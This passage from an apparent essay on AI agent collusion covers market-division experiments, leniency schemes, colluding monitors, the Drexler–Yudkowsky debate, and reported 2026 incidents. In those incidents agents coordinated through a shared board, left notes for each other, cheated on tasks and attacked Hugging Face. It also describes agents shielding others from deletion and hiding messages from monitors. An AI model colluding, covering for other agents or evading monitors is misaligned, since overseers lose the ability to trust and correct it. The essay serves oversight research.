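The number of severe runs fell from 45 to 40 with the ban. If the ban had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large almost half the time. But 90 runs are too few to rule out a modest benefit, since the 95% confidence interval ranges from 20 percentage points fewer severe runs to 9 points more. Results also differed by model, as the average rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

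Enforcing the rules clearly changed what the firms produced, but it took repeated punishment. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. Of the 90 runs, 81 had at least one penalty, so the threat of punishment alone would not be enough.

The measurement also has a problem, because the program checked for much the same signs of market division that the researchers used to rate collusion. Agents may partly have learned to avoid those signs. Average profit fell by only 16%, and the fines themselves probably account for some of that fall. The result is still impressive, but it is stronger evidence about market division than about collusion in general.

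Enforcement was also unusually easy because every firm's output was public, so the program could detect market division from production figures. It would have had far less evidence of collusion in a hiring committee.

A written ban is still worth having because it takes almost no effort to add and some models follow such rules. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

### Mixing different models

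Three of the six combinations in the market experiment paired models from different companies. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model:

| Average collusion rating | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| Different models | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

Idowu and colleagues are more hopeful, citing work by Keppo and colleagues in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models.

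Mixing models may hinder collusion that relies on hidden messages more than collusion that needs no messages. B and D would have more trouble settling on a private signal if they came from different companies, because they would share fewer conventions. But any capable model might think of dividing two products between two firms, so even dissimilar models could arrive at that pact without exchanging messages.

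Using different models in a team has little downside if several are equally good at the job. Otherwise, the overseer gets worse work in every episode where the agents are honest.

### Rewarding the first agent to confess

Cartel members often know things that investigators would take years to find. Competition authorities therefore offer full immunity to the first member that confesses and reduced penalties to those that follow. When the truck maker MAN revealed a European price-fixing cartel, it avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion.

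The offer works by making each member afraid that another will confess first. Suppose B and D each gain 4 from a pact, and the overseer deducts 10 from each colluder it catches. Without a report, it catches one pact in five. The first to report keeps its gain and avoids the penalty, and if both report, each is equally likely to be first:

| | D stays silent | D reports |
|---|---|---|
| **B stays silent** | B 2, D 2 | B −6, D 4 |
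| **B reports** | B 4, D −6 | B −1, D −1 |

B and D each do better by reporting, no matter what the other does. If both expect this, they expect to lose 1 each by colluding, so they would do better to work honestly and earn 0.

The argument is weaker for copies. If B and D always make the same choice, either both stay silent and earn 2, or both report and lose 1 on average. An agent that understands this will stay silent. In this example, silence is still better for such an agent if its copy makes the same choice more than 77% of the time. An agent that treats its copy's choice as already fixed would still report, and it is unclear which way current models would reason.

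Larger rewards for reporting could encourage collusion. To make two perfectly matched copies report, the overseer would have to reward them more for reporting than they earn by staying silent. Since silent collusion already earns them more than honest work, they could then profit by colluding just to report it. Idowu and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which agents take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards.

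Immunity also gives an agent no incentive to report if penalties don't deter it, and penalties may do little to deter agents that developers can copy or restart. If the penalty in the example were zero, B would earn 4 whether it reported or not.

Leniency looks more promising during training, when a lower score does change future behaviour. Copies of an agent share one network, so rewarding one copy for a truthful report should make every later copy more likely to report. Copying, otherwise a weakness, therefore helps here. However, agents could learn to report only the kinds of collusion that came up in training.

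The overseer could also reward agents outside the coalition for reporting it. In the hiring committee, A might earn a bounty for exposing B and D. If A gains 5 for a correct report and loses 1 for a false one, it should report whenever it thinks the chance of collusion is above one in six. Raising the penalty for a false report to 5 moves that threshold to one in two. But somebody has to check each report, and agents could use false ones to harm competitors.

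An agent may not know that it is colluding, so asking it to confess will not always work. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule by Banerjee that instead guarantees the income of the first seller to cut its price, paying out only if rivals retaliate. In the earlier pricing example, a seller that undercut and then faced two rounds of retaliation earned 27, compared with 30 for keeping the high price. Topping up its income from 6 to 10 in each of those two rounds would raise its total to 35. In theory, the guarantee never has to pay out, because its existence is enough to bring prices down.

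Some agents are probably more likely than others to use a reporting channel. As far as the investigators could tell, none of OpenAI's agents on the internal board alerted a human. But about a quarter of the agents audited at Google DeepMind objected to the fake proofs in some way, and a channel with authority behind it might have stopped the cheating sooner.

### When the monitor has a reason to look away

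An AI used to monitor other AIs could also collude with them. The economist Jean Tirole studied the same problem in human organisations in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). In one of his examples, a worker makes parts for an owner who cannot tell good parts from faulty ones, so the owner hires an engineer to inspect a sample and report the number of faults.

If the worker and engineer cannot make side deals, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage and pay the worker less when the engineer reports faults. Because the wage is fixed, the engineer gains nothing by lying.

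Bribery ruins this arrangement. Suppose the worker earns 100 after a clean report and 40 after a bad one. A worker who has made faulty parts can pay the engineer 30 to hide them, which leaves each 30 better off. Tirole concludes that the engineer is not worth hiring if the owner never sees any other sign of quality.

The owner could outbid the worker by paying the engineer more than 60 for each bad report, but that encourages the engineer to invent faults. The owner could instead narrow the gap in the worker's pay from 60 to 20, which leaves less money for a bribe but gives the worker less reason to be careful. If there is a later sign of quality, such as customer returns, it would be better to tie the engineer's pay to it.

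A bribe can be a favour rather than money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French state enterprises usually sided with their workers and were poor sources of information about them. Favours are easier to exchange in a long relationship, which Tirole thinks helps to explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants around.

A monitor built on the same model as the agents may hide their faults without a bribe. Suppose it cares half as much about an agent's success as the agent does. If reporting a fault would lower the agent's payoff by 60, hiding it is worth 30 to the monitor, and there is no payment to trace. The overseer would have to reward an accurate report by more than 30, without knowing how much the monitor cares. The monitor may not care at all, but AI agents have protected other agents from deletion, so the worry is reasonable.

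Replacing the monitor often would help less than rotating staff does. A new copy of the same model has no history with the agents, but it has the same training and may be just as likely to side with them. Rotation should therefore include models from other developers. However, in Tailor and colleagues' tests, some models were much worse than Gemini at reading messages that Gemini had hidden, so the most independent monitor may also miss the most hidden messages. An overseer could use one monitor from the agents' own model family and another from outside it, and investigate if either raises an alarm.

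Test cases can substitute for customer returns. If the overseer secretly adds episodes it knows are collusive, it can reward the monitor for catching them and replace a monitor that misses too many. This works only if the monitor can't tell the tests from real episodes.

A monitor can also help a coalition by not looking very hard. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts payment in advance to stop monitoring. In the extended model, the owner can ignore this possibility when monitoring is likely to produce information with little effort. This result is more encouraging for monitors that read every message than for AI investigators that must decide how much work to put into each alarm.

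### Would very capable systems collude anyway?

These measures assume that the overseer can set agents against each other. Researchers disagree about whether that would still be possible with systems far more capable than people.

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2022, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), that dividing large tasks among competing specialist AI systems would make collusion harder to sustain. Some systems would suggest plans, others would look for flaws, and people would use their advice to choose a plan. He argues that collusion would be fragile if the systems were numerous and different, communicated little, made one-off decisions, and lacked shared knowledge of their situation. Every critic would also have to take part, since any one of them could expose the collusion.

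Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they can reason reliably about each other's code. He expects 20 superintelligent systems with different goals to cooperate without including humanity. In his example, one system designs a dangerous technology and another, with different goals, checks the design. The designer commits to sharing what it gains with any checker that lets the design through. A sufficiently capable checker could verify that commitment even though people could not.

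Much depends on how likely each critic is to speak up. Suppose a deceptive plan faces 20 independent critics that can all see the flaw:

| Chance that each critic reports the flaw | Chance that nobody reports it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

Drexler's proposal works well in the first row, even though each critic usually stays silent. If Yudkowsky is right, the real situation is closer to the last row. If the critics were copies that always made the same choice, and each had a 20% chance of reporting, there would be an 80% chance that none of them reported, however many there were. Drexler's case therefore depends on the critics being diverse.

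Drexler and Yudkowsky also disagree about what goals AI systems will have. Suppose a checker earns 1 for reporting a flaw in a design and values its promised share of the designer's gains at 50. It would do better to approve the design if the chance that the designer would deliver that share were above 2%. But if the checker's only goal is a high score on the present task, the designer has nothing to offer it. Drexler thinks developers can get very capable results from systems with such narrow roles, without building anything like a single agent with far-reaching goals. Yudkowsky expects powerful systems to have far-reaching goals and to be able to act on them together.

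The 2026 incidents are more relevant to Drexler's conditions than to Yudkowsky's prediction. Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier, and OpenAI's internal board met most of them:

| Collusion is easier when | OpenAI's internal board |
|---|---|
| Only a few agents are involved | No, about 1,200 took part |
| It can succeed without everyone | Yes, agents could cheat even if others refused |
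| The agents are similar | Yes, one model ran about 95% of those that attacked Hugging Face |
| They communicate freely | Yes, once they had found the board |
| They interact repeatedly and see what others do | Yes, over several days |
| They all know these conditions hold | Largely, because they could read the same board |

The incident therefore doesn't refute Drexler's claim that collusion would be difficult among diverse, separated systems, but it does count against his view that developers will find it natural to build such systems. Running many copies of the best available model is convenient, and OpenAI did so on tasks that gave the copies a common problem. It tried to separate them but left a shared service open.

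OpenAI's agents did not verify each other's commitments, so we can learn little from the incident about systems that can. The agents coordinated with ordinary messages and mostly had the same goals, and some kept promises that nobody could enforce. Agents can evidently collude without the abilities that Yudkowsky describes, although the incident is weak evidence about what agents with conflicting goals would do.

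Forgetting between tasks protects an overseer from collusion only if agents have nowhere to write. OpenAI's agents got around the lack of a shared memory by leaving notes for each other. This weakens the argument of one commenter on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, who was tempted to predict that the whole problem of collusion was "science fiction that won't happen" because a system serving separate requests would remember nothing of earlier ones.

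Drexler's list is a sensible guide to designing the agents that companies use today, whoever is right about superintelligence. Relying on it for much more capable systems would require evidence that those systems still report each other when they could gain by staying silent. Experiments with today's models cannot provide that evidence.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced several changes after the incidents. Stronger security for its research systems should help most against the kind of collusion that happened in July, because the agents depended on a shared server. Wider monitoring and the rule that staff pause an activity after an unresolved severe alert should help the company respond faster if agents collude anyway. OpenAI also plans to penalise more misaligned behaviour during training, which is riskier because agents may learn to hide it.

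Even with these changes, copies of one model would still work on similar tasks and share an interest in getting past the same obstacles. OpenAI could weaken that interest by removing impossible tasks, or by giving agents some credit for correctly reporting that a task cannot be done. Nearly all the tasks discussed on the board had not been solved by any model, so either step might have removed much of the agents' reason to look for help. Agents would learn to give up on tasks that were merely hard, though, unless the credit was smaller than the reward for a solution and OpenAI checked some of the reports.
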